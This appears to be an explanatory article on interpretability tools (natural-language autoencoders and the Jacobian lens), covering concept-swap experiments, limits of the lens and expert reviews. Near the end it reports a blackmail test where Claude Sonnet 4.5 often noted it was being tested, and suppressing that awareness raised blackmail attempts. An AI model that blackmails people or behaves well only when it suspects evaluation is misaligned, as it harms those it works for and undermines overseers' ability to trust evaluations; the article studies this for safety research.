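The chronicle example shows why some falsehoods survive training. The verbaliser is rewarded for helping the reconstructor, and naming a real Korean chronicle helps the reconstructor produce an activation typical of Korean history, whether or not the passage names that chronicle. The measurements fit this explanation. Removing a false but related statement from a description harmed the reconstruction more than removing an unrelated one, and removing a true statement harmed it most. These differences were averages, and too noisy to identify individual falsehoods reliably.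 The rate of false statements also stayed roughly the same throughout training.

Statements about a text's general theme were right more often than names or quotations, and statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true than those that appeared once. The researchers therefore trust repeated themes more than details that appear only once.

That is sensible, but they could only work out this rule for statements about the text, which anyone can check against the original. If a description mentions an intention to mislead a grader, there is no original to check. The verbaliser is also a capable language model, so it could add a plausible inference that was never in the activation. Given an activation that represents only carrots and rhyme, it might infer the rabbit.

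### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 Anthropic presented the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, which corrects the logit lens for what the later layers do. The method doesn't need a second model to write anything.

A *Jacobian* is a table of slopes. Each entry measures how fast one output of a function changes as one input changes. The counting network for XOR has two inputs and one output, so its Jacobian has two entries. Both are 1 at the input (0.2, 0.2) and −1 at (0.8, 0.8).

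As this example shows, slopes depend on where one measures them. In a language model they depend on the whole prompt. Imagine a pattern of activity that stands for "spider". These invented numbers give the effect of strengthening it slightly in three prompts:

| Prompt | Change in score for "spider" | For "eight" | For "web" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the number of legs | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Asks where the animal lives | 0.3 | 0 | 0.9 |
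| Asks for the animal's name | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

In the first prompt alone, the pattern looks as though it means "eight". The average brings out "spider", the word that the pattern makes more likely across different uses. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 prompts, and over the effects on all later tokens as well as the current one, since a model may not mention a concept until several words later. For each layer, they calculated

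J = average of ∂(final list at this or a later token)/∂(list at this layer and token).

To read a list h from that layer, they multiply it by J and apply the model's usual final step, which gives each word a score. In the two-number example, J would swap the numbers back, so that (0, 3) correctly gives "cat". Sorting the scores ranks words by how much the activation, on average, makes the model more likely to say them now or later.

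Averaging can also hide effects. The two Jacobians of the counting network average to 0 and 0, although both inputs affect the output at both points. A pattern in a language model that makes a word more likely in half of all contexts and less likely in the other half would disappear from the J-lens in the same way.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The J-lens lists "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To find out whether the model was using it, Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly the activations pointed in the "spider" and "ant" directions. When they swapped the two values and left the rest of the activations unchanged, the model answered "6".

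They repeated this with 50 questions that have an unstated middle step, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed to match the replacement in 70% of trials for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The model seems to have used the animal before it arrived at the number, because swapping the middle step worked about 17% earlier than swapping the answer. If the "spider" direction had already contained a bit of "8", so that the swap changed the answer directly, both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

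Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes another test, in which replacing the model's inner pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed its answers to questions about the capital, language, continent and currency. The model evidently used the same pattern to answer all four kinds of question. Across all such tests, which also covered months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, rising to 101 at double strength. Most of the failures involved concepts that appeared only weakly in the J-lens before the swap.

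### How much the word lists cover

At any moment, about 25 of the J-lens directions are active enough to stand out from chance. The *J-space* is the activity that a small number of these directions can account for, and it never makes up more than 10% of the variation in the model's activations. The J-lens mostly gives unreadable results in roughly the first third of the layers.

But 10% of the variation can have much more than 10% of the influence. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues found the direction for each unstated middle step without using the J-lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. Swapping the inside part changed the answer in 61% of trials, while swapping the much larger outside part changed it in 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when they stopped the outside part from affecting the J-space later on.

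With scores of 0.6 to 0.8, the NLAs miss 20% to 40% of the variation, which might include something important if a small share can decide an answer.

The rest of the activity also affects what the model writes. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its internal activity. When asked to name the language, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes this as two routes for using the same fact, only one of which the swap disrupts.

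In another test, the model continued a text whose lines were all about the same length. It broke its own lines in roughly the right place, so it must have been keeping track of their length, but the J-lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared and the model answered "46". Replacing the numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed this answer to "65" but didn't affect where the model broke its lines. A word's absence from a J-lens list is therefore poor evidence that the model isn't using the information.

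This is a serious limitation for safety work. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful habit might become so well practised that it bypasses the J-space, as line-breaking does.

Viswanath, a forum user, found a case where the two translation methods might complement each other. Viswanath injected known concepts into a model, some inside the J-space and some outside, and reported that the model itself could name only those inside, while an NLA named both kinds. The NLA gave no false positives in four kinds of control test. Because the concepts were injected artificially, the result may not hold for concepts that arise naturally.

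### Outside reviews and new experiments

Anthropic invited several experts to comment on the J-lens and published their responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was convinced that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results, and that the J-lens gives useful access to it. His team had reproduced the core findings in Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from another developer, so the findings aren't unique to Claude.

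Nanda was more reserved about the lens as a practical tool. He expects it to suggest explanations an investigator might not have thought of, but also to miss important things and produce many false positives. The lens finds the values a model is working with but not how the model calculates them, so a list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model gets from one to the next.

The lens can only name concepts that have their own token. Many models split numbers into digits, for instance, so they have no token for "22" even if they have an inner direction for it. Gurnee and colleagues found that "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads, showed up as the separate words "prompt" and "injection", which a person has to combine. The researchers have begun work on a version for longer phrases.

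The lens's output depends heavily on the model's vocabulary. Qwen has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, and Nanda's team saw tokens meaning "what does this mean" become active on ambiguous sentences. A model without such a token could have the same inner state, but this version of the lens couldn't show it as a single token.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache also commented on the work. They helped develop global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Anthropic's researchers had used this theory to interpret the J-space. Dehaene and Naccache thought 25 simultaneous concepts was suspiciously many, since most estimates for human working memory are three or four. They suggested that several words on the list might describe a single idea.

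The researchers responded with new experiments, in which the model read lists of up to 80 words. After the model had read only "shark", the J-lens showed "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". With lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were present at a time, and only one or two in any single layer. With lists from one category, nearly all 80 words soon appeared, including many the model had not yet read. So if "whale" is on a J-lens list, the model may just be processing something about the sea.

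Dehaene and Naccache also asked whether concepts enter the J-space gradually or, as their theory predicts for the brain, all at once. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the name of a country with a numerical mixture of two names. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the proportions of the mixture. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it was usually close to the activation for one country or the other. A person reading the list may therefore see a clear "France" in the middle layers and not realize that the input was ambiguous.

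### Measurements and hypotheses

The J-lens correctly measures which words an activation makes more likely, on average and to a first approximation. In this limited sense, the list of words is a reading. The statement "The model worked out that the animal was a spider and used this to find the number of legs" is a hypothesis about one particular run. It would have remained a guess if the researchers had only looked at the list, but it became a well-supported reading when the swap changed the answer from 8 to 6.

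A description from an NLA is a hypothesis, because the verbaliser that writes it is another network that nobody can read. People have to judge the verbaliser by its training objective and its record, as they do other unread systems. The objective rewards reconstruction, and the record includes a description of a white jacket that wasn't there. A fluent sentence such as "this feels like a constructed scenario" is easier to understand than the word "fake" on a J-lens list, but that doesn't make it better evidence.

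Interventions can be ambiguous too. In the blackmail scenario, Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-lens directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario" from Sonnet 4.5. The share of responses in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The model may have recognised the test and behaved better because of it. Nanda's review raises a simpler explanation. The change also made it harder for the model to write the word "fake", and a model that can't write down its suspicion may reason differently from then on. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by preventing the model from writing those words while leaving its middle layers alone, and counting the blackmail attempts again.

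The strongest cases combine a translation with another kind of evidence. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user long before the answer began. One prompt mentioned vodka, but the references to Russian started before that word. The model also still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers began to suspect faulty training data, and later found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. Anyone with the training data could have found those examples without an NLA, but they would first have needed a reason to look.
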